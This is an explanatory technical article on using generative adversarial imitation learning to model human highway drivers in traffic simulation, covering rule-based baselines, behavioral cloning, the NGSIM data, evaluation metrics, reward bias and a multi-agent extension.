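# Adversarial imitation for modeling human driver behavior in traffic simulation

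## Learning human driving from recorded traffic: the problem and the method

A driver model is a program that decides how a simulated human-driven vehicle accelerates and steers. Companies that develop self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, so they need driver models that behave roughly as people do. Some driver models follow hand-written rules. Others learn from recordings of real traffic, and since 2017 researchers have built a series of these with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a driving policy and a classifier against each other. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a simulated driver observes to a probability distribution over its actions. The classifier scores how closely a given situation and action resemble recorded human driving. Training continues until the classifier can no longer distinguish the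 policy's driving from the recordings.

### Why simulated traffic needs driver models

Self-driving cars already operate on public roads (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*), and someone has to show that they are safe. Driving them around and counting the accidents is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous, and Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, think that road tests alone probably cannot produce a statistically significant case for safety. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists drawbacks of the alternatives. Test tracks have none of the surprises of a real road. Driving simulators with a person at the wheel are expensive, and people drive differently when they know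 that someone is watching.

Simulation is a cheap, safe and repeatable way to test driving software, but the other traffic is hard to simulate. The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded vehicles, which follow their original paths whatever the others do. If the software under test brakes for a merging truck where the recorded human kept going, the replayed car behind it drives into its rear bumper, and the simulator logs a collision that almost any human follower would have avoided. Replay is also useless for testing negotiation, because a replayed car cannot respond to a merging vehicle by yielding or closing the gap.

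### Hand-written drivers: IDM and MOBIL

The other common option is a set of rules. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use either simple rules or replay. Two rules appear throughout the research on learned drivers, mostly as baselines.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) handles following the car ahead. It takes three inputs: the vehicle's own speed, the gap to the car in front, and the difference between the two speeds. From these it computes an acceleration:

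a = a_max × [1 − (v / v_des)⁴ − (d_des / d)²]

Here a_max is the acceleration limit, v the current speed, v_des the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, d the actual gap and d_des the desired gap. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car settles at v_des. In traffic the last term grows as the gap shrinks, and the car slows down. The desired gap is a fixed minimum distance, plus a time headway multiplied by the speed, plus an extra amount when the car is closing in on its leader. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) uses a minimum distance of 1 m and a headway of half a second. With these settings, the desired gap for a car following at 20 m/s is 11 m, and it rises to about 29 m if the car is closing at 5 m/s.

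MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes") is a model of when drivers change lanes. *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL* (Treiber and Kesting, 2009) builds it on top of a car-following rule such as IDM, using the accelerations that rule would produce in a lane to measure both the lane's attractiveness and the risk of moving into it. A safety criterion rules out dangerous changes, and an incentive criterion then weighs the driver's own gain against the gains and losses of surrounding drivers. A "politeness factor" sets the weight given to those other drivers, ranging from purely selfish to cooperative driving.

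These rules need little data, are easy to understand, and produce cars that drive smoothly and rarely crash. IDM also reproduces the broad features of traffic jams. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing varied a single parameter of the model from place to place to match the kinds of congestion they had observed on German freeways.

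But IDM can produce realistic jams and still model individual drivers unrealistically. It responds only to the car directly ahead and assumes exact knowledge of the gap and the speeds. The same inputs always produce the same acceleration. It cannot represent a driver who glances at a phone, or one who eases off because brake lights have come on three cars ahead. Researchers sometimes add random noise to the output, as Kuefler and colleagues did in their comparisons, but this captures the differences between real drivers poorly.

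### Copying recorded actions, and how the copy drifts off the road

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behavioral cloning (BC), which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict what a human driver does next. Each recorded moment provides a training example that pairs the situation (speed, position in the lane, and distances to neighboring vehicles) with the driver's next action (acceleration and steering). BC needs no simulator, and it works in situations that the recordings cover well.

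Suppose the trained policy is driving a car at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane of a straight highway, and a slight steering error leaves the car pointing one degree toward the shoulder. The car then drifts sideways at about 0.4 m per second. An ordinary lane leaves a little under a meter to spare on each side, so the car will touch the line in a bit more than two seconds. A human driver would correct long before that, so the recordings contain very few moments in which a car sits a meter off center and points at the shoulder, and very few examples of how to recover. The policy therefore has to extrapolate where it most needs guidance. Its next action is likely to be worse than the last, which leads to an even less familiar situation, and the car ends up off the road.

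This is called covariate shift, the gap between the situations a policy was trained on and those its own actions lead it into. It is a serious problem partly because the training error doesn't reveal it. That error is an average over recorded situations, and it can be tiny for a policy that leaves the road within ten seconds. Kuefler and colleagues report that BC, applied to general driving with lane changes, had predicted accurately only up to a few seconds ahead.

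Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each time step cost between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for every step that the car spends off the road), and let the policy pick a different action from the human with probability ε per step, in the situations that the human visits. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the human's by as much as

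ε × T²

The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and another because, in the worst case, a single mistake spoils every step after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the bound is 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10, or a tenth of the highest possible cost. If errors did not compound, it would be on the order of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that for some problems the cost does grow that way. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound with a ceiling of T, since the cost can't exceed 1 per step. At ε = 0.001 the bound reaches this ceiling at 1,000 steps, and for longer drives it gives no information beyond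 the maximum possible cost.

This is a worst case, and the shortfall may well be smaller in highway driving. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes BC trained with the logarithmic loss, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the recorded action. It shows that the shortfall grows at most linearly with the length of the task if the demonstrator is deterministic and follows one fixed rule throughout. If the demonstrator acts randomly, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition akin to "mistakes are recoverable" removes it. Human drivers appear random to any model given only their speeds and positions, so the linear result does not apply to them directly. But drivers can usually recover from a small drift, which may satisfy the recoverability condition. The analysis also assumes that the class of policies contains the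 demonstrator's own, which is hard to believe when the demonstrator is a person and the policy is a network with a few dozen inputs. The theory therefore leaves open how large the shortfall is on a highway, and experiments are needed to measure it.

Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most u × T × ε if ε is measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u around 1, the bound is the 0.1 from before. Their algorithm, DAgger, achieves this by letting the learner drive, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation that came up, and retraining on the answers. DAgger can't be used with recorded traffic because the recorded drivers can't be asked. The remaining option is closed-loop training, in which the policy drives in a simulator and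 experiences the consequences of its own actions. This requires another way to give the policy feedback on how well it is doing.

### The occupancy distribution

That other way starts from a different description of what it means to imitate someone. BC asks whether the policy does what the human did, one situation at a time. One can ask instead how often each combination of situation and action comes up over a whole drive. The answer is the occupancy distribution, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues define as

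ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s)

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the driver is in situation s at step t, and π(a | s) is the probability that the driver takes action a in that situation. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) scales the result so that it sums to 1 over all situations and actions.

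In the drifting example, BC compares steering angles in the middle of the lane, where the policy and the human agree almost perfectly. Their occupancy distributions are still far apart, because the policy spends much of its time a meter off center and the human spends almost none there. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced the method, relies on an earlier result that each occupancy distribution belongs to exactly one policy. A policy that matched the human's occupancy distribution exactly would therefore be identical to the human's, and would do as well as the human by any standard that scores situations and actions.

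Demanding an exact match is impractical, though, because a recording is finite and most combinations of situation and action never occur in it, even harmless ones. A policy that had to match the recorded frequencies exactly could never enter a situation missing from the data. Ho and Ermon therefore used a classifier to get a softer measure of distance between the two distributions.

### The GAIL objective and the training loop

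The classifier is the discriminator, D. It takes a situation and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, with values near 1 meaning "human". The objective, in the form that Kuefler and colleagues use, is the sum of two averages:

V = average over human pairs of log D(s, a) + average over policy pairs of log(1 − D(s, a))

Training adjusts the discriminator to make V large and the policy to make V small. V is large when D is close to 1 on recorded driving and close to 0 on the policy's driving. With the best possible discriminator, V measures (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between the two occupancy distributions. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Ho and Ermon's version also includes an optional bonus for policies whose actions vary. Ho and Ermon, like Bhattacharyya and colleagues, label the classes the other way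 round, with D near 1 for the policy. Replacing D with 1 − D turns one form into the other and leaves the reward unchanged.

The policy cannot simply follow the slope of V downhill, because its actions pass through a simulator that the algorithm treats as a black box. It has to learn by reinforcement, from a reward. The loop goes like this:

1. Rollouts. Start the simulator from a recorded moment of traffic, hand one or more vehicles to the current policy, and let it drive for some seconds. Store every situation it meets and every action it takes.
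2. Discriminator update. Take a batch of these pairs and a batch of human pairs, and adjust D by a gradient step so that it gives the human pairs higher scores and the policy's pairs lower ones.
3. Surrogate reward. Give each step of the rollouts the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)). The word "surrogate" is there because nobody knows what human drivers are really optimizing, and this quantity stands in for it.
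4. Policy update. Change the policy so that its rollouts collect more total reward, by trust-region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO limits how much the policy's action probabilities may change in one update. The limit matters because the estimate of which direction is better comes from a finite number of rollouts and is noisy, and one large step in a wrong direction can wreck a policy that was driving decently.

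Then the loop starts over with the new policy. After enough rounds, if all goes well, D hovers around one half everywhere.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator's output, D, is the human frequency of a pair divided by the sum of the human and policy frequencies. A pair that is three times as common in the policy's driving as in human driving has a D of 1/4 and a reward of 0.29. A pair that is equally common in both has a D of 1/2 and a reward of 0.69, and one that is nine times as common in human driving has a D of 0.9 and a reward of 2.3. The reward approaches infinity as D approaches 1, and it is 0.69 when the policy's pairs are indistinguishable from human ones. Kuefler and colleagues mistakenly write that it approaches infinity as the pairs become indistinguishable.

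The policy can learn to recover when the car is pointing at the shoulder, even though the recordings contain no instructions for doing so. Situations near the road edge turn up often in the policy's rollouts and rarely in the recordings, so the discriminator D learns to score them low, and the policy gets little reward there. TRPO optimizes total reward over the rollout, so the low reward also counts against the small steering error two seconds earlier, and the policy finds a correction by trial. Kuefler and colleagues also end a rollout early when the car crashes, leaves the road or drives in reverse. Because the reward is always positive, a crash loses all the reward the car would have collected afterwards, regardless of what D has learned about crashes.

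In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulator time, about as many simulated steps as it takes to train a policy from scratch on a known reward. The experiments covered nine control tasks with simulated physics, and the "expert" was a trained policy. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while BC never got past 60% of the expert's performance. On one task, Reacher, BC did better with less data. These results are limited evidence of how well GAIL would imitate people on a highway, because the expert was synthetic and the researchers could record its actions and situations perfectly.

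### The NGSIM recordings

Much of the highway research uses the public US Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) recordings, which cover two roads for 45 minutes each at ten frames per second. The US-101 site in Los Angeles is about 640 m long, with five main lanes and a sixth for entering and leaving. The I-80 site in the San Francisco Bay Area is about 500 m long and has six main lanes, one of them for high-occupancy vehicles, plus an on-ramp. On both roads the traffic goes from uncongested to fully congested, and drivers have to merge and squeeze past each other, which makes the data attractive for modeling interaction. Kuefler and colleagues trained only on the cars, leaving out trucks, buses and motorcycles.

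Each road was recorded for 45 minutes at ten frames per second, which gives 27,000 frames per road with many vehicles in each. However, each vehicle is recorded only briefly. A car at 25 m/s crosses the whole US-101 site in about 26 seconds, so the data don't show what any free-flowing driver does over several minutes. The data also cover only two stretches of Californian highway, so they include no intersections, pedestrians or snow.

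Small measurement errors in the recorded positions produce large errors in the speeds and accelerations computed from them. If a single frame places a car 10 cm too far forward, then at ten frames per second the car's apparent speed is 1 m/s too high going into that frame and 1 m/s too low coming out of it. The apparent acceleration at that frame is then off by 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and far above the 3 m/s² threshold researchers use for hard braking. Raw positions are therefore unsuitable for training. Both Kuefler and colleagues and Bhattacharyya and colleagues first smoothed the paths with an extended Kalman filter, which blends each measurement with a prediction from a simple model of how a car moves. Smoothing removes impossible accelerations, but it can also make a real emergency stop look gentler than it was. The "human" rate of hard braking that a learned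 driver has to match therefore depends partly on the filter.

### How researchers score a simulated driver

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose driving is being learned or scored at a given moment. Kuefler and colleagues scored theirs over ten-second rollouts, with these measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Trajectory error | Root of the average squared difference between the simulated and the recorded vehicle at a given time horizon (1 s, 2 s and so on), for position, speed or distance from the lane center |
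| Collision rate | Share of rollouts in which the ego vehicle hits another vehicle |
| Off-road duration | Average number of time steps per rollout that the ego vehicle spends more than 1 m outside the outermost road marking |
| Hard-brake rate | How often the ego vehicle decelerates by more than 3 m/s² |
| Lane-change rate | Average number of lane changes per ten-second rollout |
| KL divergence | Difference between the simulated and the recorded distribution of a quantity such as speed, acceleration or turn rate |

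Trajectory error is the most natural of these measures and the easiest to misread. For example, if two lane centers are 4 m apart and drivers end up in each lane half of the time, a perfect driver model also picks each lane half of the time. It will be in a different lane from the recorded driver in half of the comparisons, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 2.8 m. A model that always drives along the line between the lanes is 2 m off every time, so it scores better even though people don't normally drive that way. Trajectory error is informative over a second or two, when drivers have little room for choice. Over longer horizons, it increasingly penalizes models for legitimate choices that the recorded driver happened not to make.

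Replay inflates the collision rate. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react, so even a cautious driver model will be in a few crashes that are not its fault. Kuefler and colleagues added an emergency-braking rule to the replayed cars behind the ego vehicle to reduce this. They also reported the hard-brake rate, partly because it captures dangerous moments that don't end in a crash. The target for both rates, and for lane changes, is the human value, so a simulated driver that never brakes hard is unrealistic, as is one that does so constantly.

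The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. Kuefler and colleagues sorted the values of each quantity into 100 equal bins, once for the recordings and once for the simulation. The divergence is the sum over all bins of P × log(P / Q), where P and Q are a bin's frequencies in the two histograms. It is zero when the histograms are identical and has no upper limit, so it is mainly useful for ranking models on the same quantity. It also ignores the order in which values occur. A driver who steers gently through a left bend and then a right one can have the same histogram of turn rates as a driver who jerks the wheel left and right ten times a second.

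## One learned driver among recorded cars (2017)

In 2017 Kuefler and colleagues trained GAIL drivers on recordings from the two NGSIM highways. In each simulation the policy controlled one car, and nearly all the traffic around it followed the recordings. They concluded that the GAIL driver stayed realistic for longer than one trained by behavioral cloning, and that it crashed and left the road less often. The realism claim holds up fairly well, apart from some odd steering, but the crash claim is harder to interpret because both the test traffic and the training reward affect the crash count.

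### What the policy observes and controls

The policy receives 51 numbers ten times per simulated second. Eight describe the ego vehicle and its lane: speed, length, width, sideways offset from the lane center, heading relative to the lane, curvature of the lane, and the distances to the left and right lane markings. Another 40 come from 20 simulated beams spread evenly around the car, like those of a laser scanner. Each beam gives the distance to the first vehicle it hits, up to 100 m away, and the rate at which that distance is changing. The last three are indicators that switch from 0 to 1 when the car collides, leaves the road or drives in reverse.

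Twenty beams are few for a highway, since neighboring beams are 18 degrees apart. If one beam points straight ahead, lanes are 3.7 m wide and cars are 1.8 m wide, the beams miss a car in the middle of the next lane once it is more than about 14 m ahead, and that car affects none of the 51 numbers. The ego vehicle covers 14 m in just over half a second at 25 m/s, and human drivers look much further ahead than that before they change lanes.

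Kuefler and colleagues deliberately left the car's previous action out of the policy's inputs. A person's acceleration is usually close to what it was a tenth of a second earlier, so a network can predict recorded actions quite well by repeating the last one and ignoring the road. When the previous action was included, their policies relied on it too heavily. Even when they replaced it with random noise early in training, the policies drove worse with it than without it.

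The policy controls acceleration and turn rate, which is how fast the car's heading changes. For each, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the simulator draws a value at random from that curve. The draw is random because people don't always do the same thing in the same traffic. The simulator then computes the car's motion with a "bicycle model", which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel.

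Kuefler and colleagues compared two network designs, training each once with BC and once with GAIL, which gave four neural driver models. The feedforward network maps the current 51 numbers straight to an action, through layers that narrow from 256 units to 32. The recurrent network adds a layer of 32 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry information from earlier moments. Memory should help because each beam stops at the first vehicle it hits, so a car that was visible a second ago may now be hidden behind a truck.

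### The other cars, the baselines and the test

Every simulation starts from a frame of the NGSIM recordings. The simulator picks one car at random, lets the model under test drive it, and runs for 100 steps (ten seconds). It stops early if the car crashes, leaves the road or reverses.

The other cars replay their recorded paths, but one that is about to hit the ego vehicle from behind switches to IDM and keeps to the center of the nearest lane. The switch happens when IDM calls for braking harder than 2 m/s². With the settings that Kuefler and colleagues list, a car following at 20 m/s and closing at 5 m/s switches when the gap falls below about 36 m. This rule prevents most collisions from behind, but no similar rule protects the ego vehicle from the side or the front. A replayed car still changes lanes exactly when and where it did in the recording, even if the ego vehicle is now in the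 way.

Kuefler and colleagues compared the four networks with three simpler models:

- The static Gaussian draws every action from one fixed bell curve that they fitted to the recorded actions. It ignores the road and the traffic entirely.
- Mixture regression is an older form of BC. It describes how inputs and actions occur together as a blend of several bell curves, then reads off the likely actions for the current inputs.
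- The rule-based driver uses IDM for speed and MOBIL to choose lanes, with a simple controller that steers toward the lane center and a little random noise on the accelerations.

Each model drove 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each, for a total of 20,000 rollouts, or up to 55 hours of simulated driving, so chance should have little effect on the averages. The GAIL policies had trained in the same test environment, with the same highways and replay rules, and Kuefler and colleagues do not mention setting any recordings aside for testing. The results therefore show only how well each model drives on these two stretches of road. GAIL also had the advantage of having practiced under test conditions, while the BC policies had learned only from the recordings and had never driven in the simulator.

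### Where GAIL beat cloning, and where it did not

Kuefler and colleagues published their results as charts and described them in words, so the comparisons are firmer on direction than on size.

The feedforward BC policy had the smallest trajectory errors of all the models up to a horizon of about two seconds. Its errors then accumulated, while GAIL's paths stayed stable over the five seconds of the comparison. This is as expected from covariate shift, since the car is still close to recorded situations for the first two seconds.

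The difference was larger in the counts of unrealistic events. Only the GAIL policies and the rule-based driver stayed on the road for extended stretches. Among the learned models, GAIL also had the lowest collision rates, well below those of BC networks with the same architecture. Its lane-change rate was closer to the human rate than that of any other model, including the rule-based driver. This is the most persuasive evidence of imitation in the experiment, because GAIL learned a roughly human rate from examples without being trained to make a particular number of lane changes.

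The recurrent GAIL policy drove better than the feedforward one, but recurrence barely helped the BC policies. Memory of recent events evidently does not help a cloned policy recover from situations absent from its training data.

The rule-based driver stayed close to the lane center, yet its error in lane position was near 0.5 (presumably meters) at every horizon. Most of that error must come from the human drivers' own wandering. A simulated driver that holds the exact center of the lane is therefore unrealistic, even though most engineers would call that good driving.

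The static Gaussian could only drive straight and crashed often, yet its distributions of speed, acceleration and turn rate were very close to the human ones. Matching these distributions is therefore weak evidence of good driving, since a model that draws its actions from a curve fitted to human actions will match the human histogram almost by construction. The static Gaussian did badly only on the distribution of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk depends on the order of the actions, and independent draws vary more from one moment to the next than a human driver's actions do.

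The comparison also used the BC of 2017, and a 2025 experiment on highway merges sets adversarial training against much newer supervised methods.

### Steering that flips from side to side

The recurrent GAIL policy performed best overall, but it matched human driving poorly on turn rate and jerk. Kuefler and colleagues attribute this to oscillation. On a straight road, where a person holds the wheel nearly still, the policy alternated between small left and right turns, even though its actions were similar to a human's on average.

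Trajectory error misses this because the movements involved can be tiny. If a car travels at 25 m/s and its turn rate flips between +0.02 and −0.02 radians per second every tenth of a second, its heading changes by 0.002 radians per step. That moves the car sideways by about 5 mm before the next flip brings it back, which is too little for a measure of position to pick up. But the sideways acceleration, which is speed times turn rate, flips between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s² ten times a second. The resulting jerk is 10 m/s³, which a passenger would feel as constant shaking. Self-driving software that estimates a neighbor's intentions from its heading could also mistake each flip for the start of a lane change.

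The oscillation probably arises partly because the discriminator scores one situation and one action at a time, and its inputs do not include the previous action. A human who turns gently left for a whole second produces pairs that look much like alternate steps of an oscillating policy, so the discriminator can barely detect the flipping itself. It could still detect that the policy makes small turns on straight road more often than people do. Either it did not learn this well enough, or the policy could not reduce the random spread of its actions enough. Kuefler and colleagues did not test these explanations.

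Fernando, Denman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Temporal Strategic Relationships using Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the released code to train the recurrent GAIL policy on 150 demonstrations by three people in the racing simulator TORCS. The steering again oscillated, and in one of their examples the car wavered during a lane change and ended up off the road. The policy's KL divergence from human driving was 1.90 for turn rate, the worst of the six models they compared, and 1.56 for jerk. The static Gaussian had the best score for turn rate, 0.24, which is another sign that this measure can mean little on its own.

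Fernando and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a lack of history. They argue that the policy loses track of whether it is following a lane, changing lanes or overtaking, and wavers between the responses. They built a version of GAIL with two explicit memories and a penalty for abrupt changes in one of them, and its turn-rate divergence fell to 0.50. Their version also used camera images, whereas the recurrent policy had only a short list of hand-picked measurements, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. The cloned policy also oscillated in their test, with a divergence of 1.50, but in the NGSIM experiment the recurrent BC policy had matched human turn rates reasonably well. Oscillation has thus been found repeatedly in this GAIL policy, but it is not clear that adversarial training itself causes it.

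The policy also rarely braked hard. Kuefler and colleagues attributed this to its general tendency to avoid extreme actions, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeat that explanation in their 2020 review. This is a significant gap in a driver model meant to test safety software, since sudden braking by other drivers is among the situations the software most needs to handle.

### Collisions that the replayed cars cause

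The rule-based driver should hardly ever crash, yet it collided about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest this may be because the replayed cars could not react fully.

Suppose that in the recording the ego vehicle slowed down slightly and a car from the next lane moved into the gap. In the simulation, the rule-based driver does not slow down, so the gap never opens and the replayed car changes lanes into its side. IDM responds only to a car ahead in its own lane, so it cannot avoid the collision. A human in the other car would have waited or merged behind.

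How much this matters depends on how far the ego vehicle departs from the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case using 2,636 eight-second scenes from nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving. In each scene, the self-driving car followed a plausible path that differed from the one it had taken in the recording. When all the other road users simply replayed their recordings, at least one collided with the self-driving car in 83.46% of scenes, and they were at fault in an average of 0.98 collisions per scene. When the best of six learned models controlled the surrounding traffic, that average fell to 0.14.

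The 83% figure is a poor guide to ordinary highway driving, because Zhang and colleagues selected scenes in which the new path forced others to react. Their replayed cars also had no emergency braking, unlike those in the 2017 simulator. Inflation in the 2017 experiment was therefore probably much smaller, though nobody has measured it. But the 2026 result confirms the mechanism, and the drop from 0.98 to 0.14 shows that the other drivers could have avoided most of the collisions.

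The rule-based driver's collision rate may not be a good estimate of the simulator's background rate, the rate that even a careful car would have. That driver followed at a headway of only half a second, with random noise on its accelerations, so it may have caused some crashes itself. GAIL's similar total therefore doesn't show that it added almost no crashes of its own, because it could have caused crashes of a different kind and matched the total by coincidence. A count of who was at fault, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, would settle the question, but the 2017 results don't include one.

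The inflation in collision rates also differs between models, which affects the comparison between GAIL and BC. A car that drifts out of its lane meets more recorded cars that don't make room for it, so BC's higher collision rate probably reflects both bad driving and the other cars' failure to react. I still expect GAIL to outperform BC in reactive traffic because it stayed on the road much better, but I'm not sure by how much.

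The hard-brake rate was meant to back up the collision count, but it is a weak check on the GAIL policy. Because the policy rarely took any extreme action, a low rate could mean that the car seldom got into trouble, or that it got into trouble and failed to brake.

### How the reward pays for survival

The training reward is another reason to be cautious about GAIL's low crash and off-road rates. Every step gives a positive reward and a crash ends the rollout, so the policy collects more reward simply by staying in the simulation longer.

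If the discriminator cannot tell a policy from a human, D is 0.5 and the policy earns a reward of 0.69 per step, or 69.3 over a full rollout of 100 steps. If the car crashes at step 40, it has earned 27.7 and loses the other 41.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the loss is still about 31 when valued at the moment of the crash. Even a driver that looks quite inhuman, with D at 0.1, earns 0.105 per step and would lose 6.3 by crashing at step 40.

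Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how much such a bonus can achieve without any imitation. They froze an untrained discriminator so that it returned 0.5 for every input, then trained a policy on the resulting constant reward in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot in which the episode ends when the robot falls. The policy learned not to fall, since falling ended the reward, and it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat BC.

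The same property is harmful in tasks that should be finished quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two locations and a goal. The expert goes from the first location to the second and on to the goal, while a slower policy goes back once before finishing. With natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the slower policy collects a total discounted reward of 2.44 and the expert 1.78, even with an ideal discriminator that gives no reward for the step back. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, training with the always-positive reward completely failed to reproduce human demonstrations of reaching for a block. They solved this by letting the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the end of an episode, instead of leaving it at zero.

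In highway driving, this bias pushes the policy in the desired direction, because a ten-second rollout has no goal to reach early and human drivers avoid all three events that end it early. The bias is hardest to notice in cases like this. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation learning, includes a pair of tasks built to expose the problem, and it warns that performance is "spuriously high" when the bias agrees with the task.

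The effect of a crash on total reward depends on the reward formula. GAIL is also used with the reward log D, which is always negative. At D = 0.5, each step would then give a reward of −0.69, and crashing at step 40 would raise the policy's total reward by 41.6. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this incentive to end an episode early termination bias, and the opposite incentive to prolong it survival bias. They propose log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for pairs that look human and negative for the rest, and which avoided both problems in small grid-world tasks. For a driver that already looks human, this reward is zero at every step, so crashing would not reduce its total reward. The discriminator would have to discourage crashes by giving low scores to the moments that lead up to them.

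Suppose that at step 40 the policy can either carry on and risk an immediate crash, or swerve for a second in a way that looks inhuman (D = 0.1) and then drive normally. Under the 2017 reward, swerving earns 35.7 over the remaining 60 steps and carrying on earns 41.6 if there is no crash, so swerving is better once the risk of a crash exceeds about 14%. Under the reward of Jena and colleagues, the swerve loses 22 points and the crash loses none, so the policy would never swerve. This example assumes that the discriminator has learned nothing about the crash itself, which is too pessimistic, but it shows how much of the policy's caution can come from the rule that ends the rollout.

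The strength of that caution also depends on arbitrary details of the setup. A crash at step 5 forfeits 65.8, while the same crash at step 95 forfeits 3.5 because the simulation is about to end, a cutoff real drivers don't face. The feedforward policy doesn't receive the time step as an input, so it presumably learns some average of these penalties, and a longer or shorter rollout would change that average.

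Applying this to the 2017 driver is an inference, because Kostrikov and colleagues did not study driving and Kuefler and colleagues did not examine the bias. However, the reward was always positive, and the rollouts ended at a crash. The missing experiment is to train the same recurrent policy on the same highways with the discriminator frozen at 0.5 and measure how often it crashes. If it crashed about as rarely as the GAIL policy, the low collision and off-road rates would be evidence of the termination rule's effect, not of imitation.

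Such a control would probably not affect the other results. A constant reward gives a policy no reason to drive at human speeds or change lanes as often as people do, so GAIL's success on those measures has to come from the discriminator. The comparison with BC on crashes and road departures is in doubt because GAIL differed from BC in two ways. It trained in closed loop against a discriminator, and it received a bonus for surviving.

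Kuefler and colleagues suggested adding hand-written terms to the reward to penalize the oscillation and to enforce chosen behaviors, such as a particular driving style. Members of the group later penalized crashes and hard braking explicitly. They also found that a policy trained as the only learned car deteriorated rapidly when it had to control many cars at once.

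## One shared policy driving a hundred cars (2018)

Safety tests need traffic in which the cars all react to each other, but replayed cars don't react to a learned one. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) used GAIL policies to drive up to 100 cars at once. Policies trained on one car at a time did badly. The researchers addressed this with parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), which trains a single policy while it drives many cars. PS-GAIL produced steadier traffic than single-agent GAIL, but every car follows the same policy.

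### Why a good driver fails among copies of itself

The 2017 policy learned to drive among replayed human drivers, who hold their lanes and keep human following distances. Suppose the same policy now controls two cars, one behind the other. The leader wobbles slightly in its lane, as the policy did in 2017, and sometimes slows for no visible reason. No leader in training behaved like that, so the follower will probably respond badly. A third car behind the follower would then have a leader that behaves even less like the ones in training.

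This is covariate shift again, but now the neighbors' errors can cause it even when the policy itself drives well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that GAIL deals with covariate shift only if the training and test environments are identical, and the neighbors are part of the environment. A policy that matches the human occupancy distribution when driving among replayed cars can be far from it when driving among copies of itself.

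Even if the cars never affected each other, a run with more learned cars would be more likely to include a failure. If each car has a 2% chance of leaving the road in a 20-second run, at least one of 100 cars will do so in 87% of runs. When cars do interact, that car may also cause others to leave the road.

The policy may also have learned to pay too little attention to the traffic behind it, because it trained among replayed cars whose emergency-braking rule let it brake abruptly at little risk. Cars driven by copies of the policy have no such rule.

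### Highway driving as a Markov game

A Markov game is a standard description of several decision-makers in a shared environment. As *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it, every participant chooses an action at each step, and the current state and all the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each participant tries to maximize the expected total of its own reward. On a highway, the participants are the drivers, the state includes every car's position and speed, and nobody knows the reward functions.

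*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended GAIL to general Markov games, learning a separate policy for each demonstrator. Separate policies would not work on NGSIM, which records each driver only briefly and usually only once. PS-GAIL is the special case in which all the cars share one policy and one discriminator.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues justify the sharing with three assumptions, and they admit that real traffic violates all of them:

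- Homogeneous agents: every car has the same set of possible observations and actions. In reality, some vehicles can accelerate harder than others.
- Independent rewards: a car's reward depends on the state and on its own action, but not on what the others do in the same step or on what happens next. In reality, a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.
- Identical rewards: all drivers have the same reward function. In reality, people differ in how much they value a smooth ride or distance from other cars.

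They argue that the assumptions often hold approximately. The first matters little here because the group trained its models only on passenger cars. The independence assumption is also less restrictive than it sounds. If two cars head for the same gap from opposite sides, neither car's reward reflects the conflict at that moment, but a tenth of a second later each car observes the other moving toward it, and the discriminator can give both a lower score. The assumption of identical rewards is the most limiting because it rules out lasting differences between drivers.

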